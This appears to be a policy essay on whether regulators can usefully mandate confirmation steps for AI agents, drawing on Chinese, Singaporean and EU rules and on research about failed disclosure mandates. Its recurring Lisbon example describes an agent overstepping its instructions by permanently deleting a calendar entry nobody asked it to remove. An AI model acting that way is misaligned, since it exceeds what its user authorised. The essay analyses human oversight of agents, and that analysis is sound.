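# Can regulators usefully require AI agents to ask for confirmation before they act?

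## What a confirmation step is and which rules ask for one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or deleting files, over several steps toward a user's goal. It can buy a plane ticket rather than just recommend a flight, as a chatbot might. Developers often add confirmation steps, which make an agent stop before certain actions until a person approves or refuses them. Regulators have begun to take an interest in these steps. A confirmation mandate is a legal or regulatory requirement that agents have a confirmation step before certain actions.

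Confirmation steps resemble disclosure mandates, which legislators have relied on for decades. These laws require one party to give another certain information before a decision, such as the cost of a loan, the uses of personal data, or the risks of an operation. Researchers have often found that people do not read this information, or read it and decide as they would have anyway. A confirmation step may have the same weakness, because it also relies on a busy person to respond sensibly to a message. Unlike a disclosure, however, it prevents the action until the person answers, which could matter a lot.

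### One trip and the places to stop

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a three-day conference in Lisbon, for under €900 in total, and to tell a colleague the arrival time. The agent reads the user's calendar, searches airline sites and picks a flight. It enters the user's passport number in the airline's form and buys a non-refundable ticket. Then it prepays for a hotel, emails the colleague, and permanently deletes a calendar entry that clashes with the flight.

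The deletion is overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Buying a flight for the wrong day would be a different fault, since the user did ask for a flight, but the user would want to stop that too.

A developer could put a confirmation step before any or all of these actions. Before the payment, for example, the agent would stop and the user's phone would show a prompt, an on-screen message asking the user to approve or refuse. If the payment goes through without waiting for an answer, the prompt is only a notice, not a confirmation step. The software also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer, because users fall asleep or lose their signal. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends denying the action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

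Alipay, the Chinese payment company, already sells something close to this in its AI Pay service. The user first switches the function on with a voice command and an identity check. For each purchase, according to BNE Intellinews' *China's Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents*, the user then states a need, confirms the order and authorises the payment, so a single purchase has two confirmation steps. The Lisbon trip has two purchases, an email and a deletion. A cautious design that stopped at each would interrupt the user at least four times during a task they handed over to avoid thinking about it.

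Developers have found several ways to ask less often. One is the standing rule, in which a user decides in advance how the agent should handle a type of action, such as "always allow", "always ask" or "never". The traveller might always allow the agent to read the calendar, require it to ask before making payments and forbid it to delete anything. Alipay+, a related payment business, advertises its protocol for agents on this basis, promising in *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* that users need no confirmation "for every small transaction". Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has more graded rules, which IMDA presents as a case study. The agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a command on the computer can last permanently for that project or that command.

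A standing rule can seem to cover actions the developer never meant to approve. In Tencent's example, a developer approves a command that fetches a page of documentation from the web. The agent later proposes a command that begins with the same fetch but then writes a file to the disk. CodeBuddy's protections can require fresh approval in such a case.

Another way is plan approval, in which the user approves the agent's whole plan once before it starts, instead of approving each action. The traveller would see the flight, the hotel and the total price together, which is arguably a better basis for a decision than five separate requests. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it, since a yes-or-no choice doesn't suit a plan with many parts. But fares change within minutes, and IMDA also warns that an agent can drift from an earlier plan, so the agent may book a different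 trip from the one the traveller approved.

Automated review reduces the user's work by having a second program check each agent action and let it run, block it or pass it to the user. For the Lisbon trip, the program might block any action that would take spending above €900, let the agent read the calendar, and refer the deletion to the user because it looks unusual. CodeBuddy's check on suspicious commands works this way. If the second program chooses well, the remaining prompts should be the ones worth reading.

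How many prompts an agent shows therefore depends on choices that developers and users make. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capabilities. IMDA draws on the essay for a scale of four arrangements. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and in the third, only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person only observes, perhaps auditing the agent's actions afterwards. A very capable agent could operate under any of these arrangements, so there is a design choice for regulators to regulate.

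### Four jobs for one tap

The tap on "approve" before the ticket purchase can do four different jobs.

A confirmation step can inform the user. The prompt might show that the airline gives no refunds, or that the fare excludes a suitcase. Disclosure mandates share this purpose, and the step achieves it if the traveller learns something relevant, whatever they then decide.

A confirmation step can catch an error, as when the traveller notices that the flight leaves on the 13th, a day late, and refuses. Two measures are needed to judge how well a step does this. The catch rate is the share of unwanted actions that a person (or a program) refuses when asked to approve them. Someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks the actions the task needs, so the second measure is how often they make a wrong refusal, which is a refusal of an action that the user's task needed.

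A confirmation step can leave evidence that the user agreed to a specific payment, such as one to an airline. Payment firms have reason to want that evidence. AP2's developers, who built a protocol for payments by agents, point out that existing payment systems assume a human starts each payment directly. These systems can't securely check that an agent is genuine and has authority to pay, so it is unclear who is liable when a transaction goes wrong. Payment authentication law, which makes banks check who is paying, was written with the same assumption.

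A confirmation step can also slow a decision. Even a prompt with no new information puts a few seconds between an impulse and a purchase. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can require a person to write a justification before approving or rejecting, which takes much longer than tapping a button. The delay is useful for purchases such as a non-refundable airline ticket, because a buyer who reconsiders after paying can't get the money back.

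A confirmation step can do one of these jobs and fail at another. Suppose the traveller has approved nine prompts in a row and taps the tenth without reading it. The log now holds a time-stamped consent, so the step has recorded authority, but it hasn't informed the traveller or caught any errors. A traveller who does read the prompt may learn that the ticket is non-refundable and still miss the wrong date. A forced wait might prevent a rash purchase even if the traveller learned nothing from the screen. A casual question in the chat ("the 12th or the 13th?") could catch the wrong date but leave a record too vague to settle a dispute.

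The four jobs also benefit different people. Catching an error protects the user, while a record of authority helps whoever would otherwise bear the loss, often the firm. If compliance is judged only by the number of approvals, a firm could comply fully with prompts that nobody reads, and might prefer them. So it matters a great deal which job a rule is meant to secure.

### What the official texts ask for

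China, Singapore and the European Union have published texts relevant to when a person should approve or oversee an AI system's actions. A joint statement in the UK and a US bill, the AI AGENT Act, also deal with agents. The legal force of these documents varies widely.

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines. They set out policy, and much of the binding law is still to come. Their measures include faster research into regulations for agents. An official explained the reasons in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*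 (2026): agents have high autonomy and far-reaching permissions, which have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour.

In the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may take alone. Agents must stay within what the user has authorised. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

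This is a sensible way to sort decisions, but item 6 doesn't assign any actual decisions to the three classes. It leaves open the product questions that Geopolitechs lists (whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or email customers). It is also unclear what the user's final say means if an agent may buy a ticket alone. It could be a right to cancel the purchase, to switch the agent off, or to set a standing rule beforehand. A right that begins after the purchase is of little use if the ticket is non-refundable.

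The Opinions also vary the strictness of oversight by setting. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, using filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the three bodies rely mostly on self-assessment by companies, platform rules and industry self-regulation, and they encourage industry associations to write their own rules.

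The Payment & Clearing Association of China did so within four months, publishing a convention on payments by agents on 24 August 2026 under the guidance of the country's central bank. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. The convention is self-regulation for the association's members. 吴's Xinhua report, *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026), quotes an association official calling it a "flexible" instrument for building consensus. Its reach is still considerable, because those members include the institutions that manage accounts, process transactions and clear payments.

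张 (2026), in *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*, gives the fullest account of what members must do. They must strictly verify the user's identity and intention to make the transaction. They must also sign an authorisation agreement with the user that makes responsibilities clear, and use measures such as transaction limits to keep agents from overspending. They should explore sorting agents into high, medium and low risk, and explore creating a tamper-proof chain of evidence that covers the user's authorisation, the model's decision and the payment instruction, for use in resolving disputes and deciding liability. The payment service provider bears the main responsibility for the security of the user's account and money.

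"Verify the intention" probably doesn't always mean a prompt for each payment. The association expects agent payments to develop in three stages: the agent assists with a payment, pays alone under conditions set in advance, and pays alone under general conditions. The second stage would make little sense if the user still had to approve every purchase, so a standing rule can presumably count as intention. Before launching either of the later two stages, members must report to the association and complete evaluations and safety tests, according to 杜 (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*. An analyst whom 杜 quotes says that fully autonomous payment has not yet reached large scale and that most products still only assist. 吴 reports that users must also have a convenient way to turn agent payments off.

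Of the four jobs, the convention is clearly strongest on recording authority. Its transaction limits would also contain some errors by capping the damage, even if nobody notices the mistake. The central bank does not seem to consider the matter settled. Four days after the convention appeared, it was urging the financial sector to set unified rules and standards for agents in payment systems, according to Caixin Global's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026).

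Singapore's framework goes into much more detail about the confirmation step itself, though no company has to follow it. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether for their own staff or for outside users. In section 2.2.2 IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, and suggests four kinds:

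- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may trigger legal liability
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as the examples
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median
- points that users define for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

The request for approval should be short and clear. It should state the risk plainly, perhaps with a confidence score, and leave out long logs and raw data. People who approve actions should be trained in how agents typically fail and know the field well enough to judge what they see.

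IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. People are prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well so far. Version 1.5 therefore adds ways to monitor the reviewers. Organisations can track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Of the four texts, only this one suggests measures for judging whether approval works.

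The European Union's law is the strongest, but it applies least directly to most consumer agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it with a stop button or something similar.

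Almost all of these are things a person must be able to do, such as reversing a decision, and they don't require the system to wait for that person's approval. A system with a good stop button and no confirmation prompts could in principle satisfy most of the article. The exception is paragraph 5, which covers AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This confirmation requirement is unusually demanding, but it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

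Article 14 does not apply yet, because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that books trips does not resemble any of these uses, so the rules would most likely not cover it. A company cannot exempt a high-risk agent by adding a confirmation prompt. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

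### What the texts leave open

A developer who wanted the Lisbon agent to comply with all of these rules would first have to decide which actions need approval. Under IMDA's examples of irreversible actions, the agent would ask for confirmation four times, before the flight payment, the hotel payment, the email and the deletion. IMDA's framework also allows for a payment threshold of, say, €300 and standing permission for emails to colleagues, which might reduce the number to two. The Chinese Opinions do not sort these actions into classes, so the developer could not work out a number from them. The payment convention covers only the payments, so it does not apply to the deletion, the one action nobody asked for.

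Wording gets even less attention. Only IMDA offers advice on it, and "short and clear" leaves developers to work out most of the details. Who writes the explanation is a harder problem. In Tencent's example, the prompt explains a cryptic backup command in plain language and assures the user that the original database will not change. This is very helpful if it is true, but if an AI model writes the explanation and has misread the command, the user will approve it based on a wrong description. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model displays may not accurately reflect what the agent is doing.

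None of the texts sets a number for how often an agent should ask. Frequency matters because people pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly (habituation) and start approving by reflex after many prompts (approval fatigue). If both effects are strong, adding a prompt for a minor action makes the prompt for a major one less effective, and a longer list of actions that need approval could leave users less safe. Governments are also planning for very wide use. China aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 for new smart devices, agents and similar applications, a target the Cyberspace Administration of China repeats in its Q&A.

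Then there is the matter of how anyone would know that the step works. IMDA's override rate is a start, but it cannot settle the question alone. Take 1,000 actions of which 20 are unwanted. One reviewer refuses exactly those 20. Another refuses 20 perfectly good actions and approves every bad one. Both have an override rate of 2 percent, though the first has a catch rate of 100 percent and the second a catch rate of zero. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are unwanted, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of good actions that the person wrongly refuses, then

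override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

An organisation that knows only the left-hand side cannot work out *c*. A low rate might mean that the reviewer is not paying attention, or that the agent is good and *p* is tiny. Response times are also hard to interpret, since two seconds may be enough to check a cinema ticket but far too little for a contract. To learn the catch rate, someone has to know which actions were unwanted, either by investigating afterwards or by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewer stops. None of the four texts requires this, and none sets a performance standard, which is a rule that fixes a result, such as a minimum catch rate, and leaves the design to the firm.

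The texts also concern different people. Article 14 concerns people to whom an organisation has assigned oversight, and IMDA's advice on training and audits fits employees best. The traveller is a private person on a phone, with no training and no supervisor who reviews their response times. Consumers like this lack much of what might make approval effective in a company, yet they are the people to whom the Chinese texts most often give the final say.

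Before requiring confirmation steps, a regulator needs evidence on whether ordinary users who are asked to confirm refuse unwanted actions often enough to justify the interruptions and mistaken refusals. The evidence should also show whether they still do so after the hundredth prompt.

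## The theory of why mandated disclosures fail and whether it covers questions

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) gives the best-known reasons to expect little from messages that a law forces on people. The two American law professors published the article in a law review in 2011 and a book on the subject in 2014. For the article, they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates. They criticize only standard packages of information that a lawmaker orders one party to give another. They accept that information can help people, but they think supplying it this way requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, firms and recipients.

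They were writing about notices rather than questions from software, so it isn't obvious how much of the argument applies to a confirmation step.

### Why disclosures fail, according to Ben-Shahar and Schneider

Lawmakers often act on a story, such as a family that lost its home to a loan it didn't understand. Requiring disclosure is an easy response because the government spends almost nothing and the cost seems to fall on whoever withheld the information. It leaves prices and products as they were, so it appeals to people who favour free markets as well as to people who favour personal autonomy. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit. The American Prospect reports a count of 133 federal disclosure measures between 1996 and 2005. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to conclude that it needed more or better content.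 They have no equally moving story for removing a line, so mandates grow and rarely shrink.

Firms then have to carry out the mandate, which is hard even for willing ones. A doctor who must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would want to know about a drug may face a list of more than twenty side effects, even for aspirin. Unwilling firms can obey the letter of the rule but not its purpose. Almost none of the health plans that had to reveal how they paid their doctors mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. Staff at one unit of the University of Michigan's hospital gave patients the same consent statement whatever the procedure, just before it began.

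Recipients of a disclosure have the most to do. They must find the information, understand it, remember it until it matters and work out what it means for their choice. Many people don't read well enough to do this. Simpler words are only a partial fix, because explaining a complicated loan in simple words makes the disclosure longer. Recipients also lack experience, since a borrower has seen perhaps two mortgages while a lender has seen thousands.

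Better drafting can't do much about people who would rather not decide. Ende and colleagues, whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, asked patients how much they wanted information and how much they wanted to make their own medical decisions. On scales from 0 to 100, the mean scores were 80 for information and 33 for making decisions.

Finally, many short disclosures can overload people, just as a single disclosure can. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. They imagine a man named Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the warnings on his vitamins to an airline's terms. By the time he sits down to watch football, the game is in its third quarter. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing the book in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, gives the real case of a mortgage form designed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The form was much better than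 the old one and did well in the Bureau's tests, but borrowers then received it in a stack of at least 50 forms. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker uses and nobody manages. Bubb, a law professor who reviewed the book, agrees that each additional disclosure reduces the attention people pay to earlier ones.

A disclosure that nobody reads can still harm customers. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term, often because the firm hid it. If the customer signed a form that displayed the term, the firm can argue that the term wasn't hidden.

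### Replies from the critics

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85 percent of this, but objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never say what would count as success. Craswell divides their chain into nine steps and notes that a disclosure can partly succeed at most of them. If 20 percent of people remember a disclosure, it may have worked for them even though it failed for the other 80 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the 20 percent gain and how much everyone else loses.

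A disclosure that corrects one mistake can cause new ones. Pechmann, whose experiment Craswell describes, tested an advertisement in which the delivery company UPS truthfully claimed to be cheaper than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 a.m. Of the people who saw it, 37 percent wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. A small-print disclaimer cut that share to 29 percent, but the share who correctly understood the morning price also fell, from 47 to 33 percent.

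On this reasoning, a confirmation step could be worthwhile with a catch rate far below 100 percent. Let *p* again be the share of actions that are unwanted, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of good actions that the user wrongly refuses. If *L* is the loss that a correct refusal avoids, *M* the cost of a wrong refusal and *t* the cost of the user's time, then

value of one prompt = *p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M* − *t*

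Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of payments are unwanted and the user catches a fifth of them when prompted. The user also refuses 1 percent of good payments, each refusal causing €5 of trouble, and spends 5 cents' worth of time on each prompt. A prompt before a €300 payment then has a net benefit of about €1.10, even though the user misses most unwanted payments. Before a €3 payment, the same prompt has a net loss of about 9 cents.

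Craswell also separates two purposes of disclosure. A static disclosure helps buyers choose among the products already on sale, while a dynamic one gives sellers a reason to improve them. A dynamic disclosure can work even if buyers understand little of it. Some researchers found that many shoppers struggled with nutrition labels, yet Mathios found that high-fat salad dressings lost market share after a 1990 law made their producers disclose the fat content. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes may have been changing anyway.

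The fifth essay in a 2015 Regulatory Review series about the book gives more examples of firms changing their behaviour. It reports that death rates fell at dialysis centres with poor ratings after Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published the ratings, although patient numbers had not changed. Large water utilities that had to disclose contaminants cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent, although households can't easily switch supplier. The essay suggests that firms fear looking bad, and can't claim ignorance of a problem once they have had to measure it.

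The sixth essay in The Regulatory Review is more hostile to firms. It argues that people dislike burdensome decisions, such as a choice among 30 prescription drug plans, with or without disclosures. The essayist sees a deeper problem in the law, which lets firms use disclosure to bind customers to terms they would never expect. The essayist does agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider on one reform, that disclosure alone should have no legal consequences.

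In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, the essay that opened The Regulatory Review's series, Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that a tool that doesn't work doesn't necessarily have to be replaced. Craswell would compare disclosure with the realistic alternative. Ho found that New York's restaurant hygiene grades achieved little, partly because the city paid inspectors badly and some reportedly took bribes. But the same inspectors would have to run any scheme that closed dirty restaurants. A regulator who chose automated review over confirmation steps could have a similar problem if the reviewing program misread the same command that the agent had misread.

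Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that some worked well and others didn't. The successful ones fitted into decisions people were already making. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, use the term "double-sided embeddedness" for the full condition, in which users build the information into their everyday choices and firms build the users' response into theirs. A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door, for example, reaches people who are deciding where to eat, though the evidence on such grades is mixed.

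Some supporters of disclosure don't care about results in this sense. *Disclosure as Distribution*, an essay from the same symposium as Craswell's, points out that people who see disclosure as a duty of respect can call it a success as soon as the firm provides the information. One could read the right to know in China's Opinions this way, though a regulator who wants to prevent losses has to care about results.

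### Applying the argument to a confirmation step

The theory's account of lawmakers applies almost unchanged to confirmation prompts. A confirmation mandate costs the government little and bans nothing, and it would be hard to oppose after a news story about an agent that deleted someone's files. Each new story would give lawmakers another action to add to the list. Prompts are harder to keep adding than notices, however, because users resist them. People can ignore a notice and carry on, but a prompt holds up their task, so they complain, switch to another agent or choose "always allow".

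Firms would probably have more control over a prompt than over a typical notice. A regulator can prescribe how lenders calculate an interest rate, but it can't write a prompt for every action an agent might take, so the developer writes the prompt or has an AI model write it. The developer also decides which actions to bundle together and how easy it is to refuse. Users have some protection because developers don't want their customers to lose money, but less if a recorded approval shifts the loss to the user.

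A mandate might improve the agents, which would be a dynamic effect in Craswell's sense. When users refuse to confirm an action, their refusals show the developer where its agent goes wrong, and a log of them would make the fault hard to deny. Competition would do less to improve agents. Craswell notes that cigarette companies advertised their tar levels, which differed between brands, but never the official health warning, which was the same for all. If every agent must ask before it pays, the prompt gives customers no reason to prefer one agent to another, though a published overreach rate might give them one.

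The biggest differences are on the recipient's side. The information appears on the screen, so the user doesn't have to find it and has to remember it for only a few seconds. Suppose people independently have an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of the four tasks (finding, understanding, remembering and applying). About 41 percent then succeed at all four. If they only have to understand and apply the information, 64 percent succeed. This is a real gain, but it assumes that people read the prompt.

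Users are also better qualified to judge many prompts than borrowers are to judge a loan. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly describe novices dealing with experts. The Lisbon traveller knows better than anyone when the conference starts and whether anybody asked for a deletion. When a prompt is about one concrete act, the traveller can check it against what they already know instead of learning a new subject. This is probably the best reason to think questions can succeed where notices fail. It doesn't apply to prompts about computer commands or data permissions, where most users are novices again.

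Several of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's own examples stop the action until someone answers, as a confirmation prompt does. Patients sign a consent form before an operation, and websites wait for customers to click "I accept". American police must tell suspects in custody of their rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning them, and the suspects then decide whether to waive those rights. Between 78 and 96 percent do, according to research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite. People who have to answer can simply give the answer that lets them carry on. Stopping still helps someone who notices a mistake, because they can prevent it rather than read about it afterwards.

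The timing of confirmation prompts is also a weakness. Ben-Shahar lists "real-time disclosure" among the methods that lawmakers have tried without success. The prompt comes when the agent is about to act, but the traveller may be in a meeting at that moment. The traveller also isn't already making a decision that the information could inform, having handed the trip to an agent to avoid making one. Plan approval may be better timed, since it can come just after the traveller has described the trip and is still thinking about it.

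Delegation makes the reluctance to decide worse, because people who use an agent have chosen to hand off the work, whereas patients didn't choose to be ill. But refusing a ticket for the wrong day is a much simpler decision than picking one of 30 drug plans, so the reluctance might be easier to overcome.

Prompts most resemble notices in the way they accumulate, which the formula above ignores because it treats the catch rate as fixed. Suppose an agent shows a single prompt, before a €600 payment that has a 2 percent chance of being unwanted, and the user would catch half of such errors. The prompt saves €6 on average. The developer then adds nine prompts for €10 payments that are just as likely to be unwanted. If the catch rate drops to 30 percent for all ten, together they save an average of €4.14, less than the single prompt did. The added prompts help only if the catch rate stays above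 about 43 percent.

An agent's developer can see all of its prompts and remove the least useful, whereas nobody manages the whole stack of mortgage forms. The developer would lose some of that freedom if a payments regulator, a privacy regulator and a consumer agency each required their own prompts. When a person uses five agents, no developer controls the total number of prompts that person sees.

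### Predictions that evidence could check

If the argument carries over in the way described here, researchers should find the following:

- Catch rates fall as the number of prompts rises, even when the wording and the unwanted actions stay the same. If they held steady over hundreds of prompts, accumulation would be a much weaker objection to questions than to notices.
- Users catch more errors in things they already know, such as a date, an amount or a recipient, than in technical matters such as the effect of a command. Equally low rates for both would suggest that users aren't checking the content at all.
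- A prompt that demands an answer prevents only slightly more errors than the same words shown for a few seconds with a cancel button. A large difference would mean that the stop is valuable in itself, contrary to what the consent forms and police warnings suggest.
- Users who can choose "always allow" do so more often as they gain experience, including for actions that could cost them a lot.
- Firms make approving easier than refusing when a rule counts only approvals and the user bears the loss. They take more care over prompts when they would have to pay for the mistake themselves.
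- Agents overreach less over time when their developers have to report refusals, even if individual users catch few errors. This would be the hardest prediction to test, because agents are improving for other reasons too.

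## Observational studies of loan terms, privacy notices and consent forms

Researchers have recorded what people do with disclosures on credit card statements, in mortgage paperwork, on websites and in clinical trials. None of this work involves AI agents, but it covers both notices people can ignore and forms they must answer before continuing. Most of it concerns real decisions about money or health. Its usual weakness is that something else may have changed at the same time as the disclosure.

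### Credit cards and mortgages

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (the CARD Act) is unusually informative because it both required a new disclosure and limited fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the effects of both, using monthly records from 2008 to 2012 for 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law didn't cover. Fees and balances on the two types had followed similar trends before the law, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the law.

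From February 2010, each monthly statement had to show how long it would take to clear the debt, and the total cost, if the customer paid only the minimum. It also had to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. Before the change, about 28 percent of account holders with a balance were paying the minimum or less. Afterward, the share paying at roughly the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent.

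Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the most this could have saved. They assumed everyone who switched to the 36-month payment would otherwise have paid nothing that month, which gives a saving of about $24 a year per switcher. Because so few people switched, the total saving was at most 0.0076 percent of the money borrowed, or $57 million a year across the $744 billion US market.

The fee limits saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much. There was no sign that banks recovered the money by raising interest rates or lending less, as critics had expected them to. However, the estimates for customers with low credit scores are imprecise enough that higher interest could have offset up to 61 percent of the saving. Customers didn't have to do anything to benefit. For example, they paid late about as often as before, but the usual late fee dropped from $40 to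 $25, or to $35 for customers who had already paid late recently.

The comparison is a little unfair because the disclosure was meant to change repayments rather than fees, and many people who banked online would have had to open a PDF to see it. But even if ten times as many customers had switched, they could have saved at most less than 5 percent of what the fee limits saved.

One of the fee rules resembled a standing rule for an agent. A bank could charge for letting a purchase exceed the credit limit only if the customer had explicitly opted in to such fees, and then only once per billing cycle. These over-limit fees almost disappeared, which accounts for more than 60 percent of the fall in fees for customers with low credit scores. Banks mostly kept allowing the purchases but stopped charging for them. The account records don't show how many customers thought about the question, and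 many may never have answered it. Those who didn't answer were still protected, because banks couldn't charge them the fee. This is a good argument for IMDA's advice to deny an action when nobody responds.

Mortgage disclosures have a more mixed record. The improved form that Ben-Shahar found in a stack of at least 50 came into use in October 2015, as part of a rule that merged several older disclosures. The Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection, the agency responsible for the rule, assessed it in *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)* (2020). Much of its evidence on borrowers came from a national survey covering 28,449 mortgages.

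Before the rule, 79 percent of borrowers had applied to only one lender, even though comparing offers can save thousands of dollars over the life of a loan. After the rule, the share who applied to more than one rose by 3.1 percentage points. Borrowers were also about 5 points more likely to say the initial form had led them to seek a change in their loan or its closing, from a base of 16 percent. This is encouraging for confirmation steps because it means some people read the form and objected. But borrowers became 6.4 points less likely to shop around for a closing agent, who handles the final paperwork, even though the new form lists the services they can shop for.

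The Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection adjusted these figures for differences between borrowers, such as income and credit score, but it had no comparison group that kept the old forms. Other changes in the mortgage market could therefore explain some of the results. The rule was also fairly expensive. The typical lender in an industry survey put its one-time costs at $146 for each mortgage it issued in 2015.

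The strangest result concerns adjustable-rate mortgages, on which the interest rate can change over time. Among borrowers whose loan records showed they had such a mortgage, the share who said so fell from 63.7 percent before the rule to 53.6 percent after it. The Bureau has no explanation, but it notes that in a laboratory, about 93 percent of people correctly answered a question about whether the rate could change, with either the old or the new forms in front of them.

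Forgetting probably explains much of the difference between the laboratory and survey results, since borrowers usually answered the survey six to nine months after taking out the loan. Memory matters much less for confirmation prompts.

Borrowers' opinions of the forms were a poor guide to what they knew. About 89 percent called the old initial form easy to understand, and slightly more said this of the new one. Of the 184 loan officers who answered a voluntary survey, 41 percent thought the new initial form confused consumers more than the old ones, and 29 percent thought it confused them less. A regulator would learn more about whether users understand an agent's prompts by testing the users than by asking them if the prompts are clear.

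### Software licences and privacy policies

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos and colleagues tested a common argument against regulating contracts, that a minority of careful readers can protect everyone else because sellers have a reason to offer good terms to avoid losing those readers. But at these rates, a seller with 10,000 shoppers would have 10 to 20 readers, and could lose them all without much harm.

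Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar browsing records and found that more prominent licences attracted few extra readers. The people who did read a licence were just as likely to buy the product when its terms favoured the seller. Perhaps they didn't understand the terms, or understood them and wanted the software anyway.

One reason for not reading is that it would take a ridiculous amount of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year, once each:

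- 2,514 words ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy
- 10 minutes × 1,462 websites ≈ 244 hours per year

The word count is the median for privacy policies on 75 of the most popular websites, and 250 words a minute is a typical reading speed for someone with a high school education. The number of websites is less certain. McDonald and Cranor started from audience figures for March 2008, when the average user visited about 59 sites at work and 112 at home. They multiplied these monthly figures by 12, then reduced the total by roughly 30 percent to allow for sites that people return to from month to month. Their low and high estimates of annual reading time were 181 and 304 hours.

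The central estimate is that reading every policy would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. These figures are old, but reading every policy would be impractical even if it took half as long. Skimming is also slow. In an online test with 212 participants, people needed about six minutes just to find a company's street address in its policy.

Confirmation prompts take far less time to read than privacy policies. Someone who received 20 prompts a day and spent five seconds on each would need about 10 hours a year. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker reason for ignoring prompts, though people may still find them tedious.

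Software licences and privacy policies often appear only as links, which shoppers can ignore. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch studied a sign-up process in which people had to accept or decline. They asked 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

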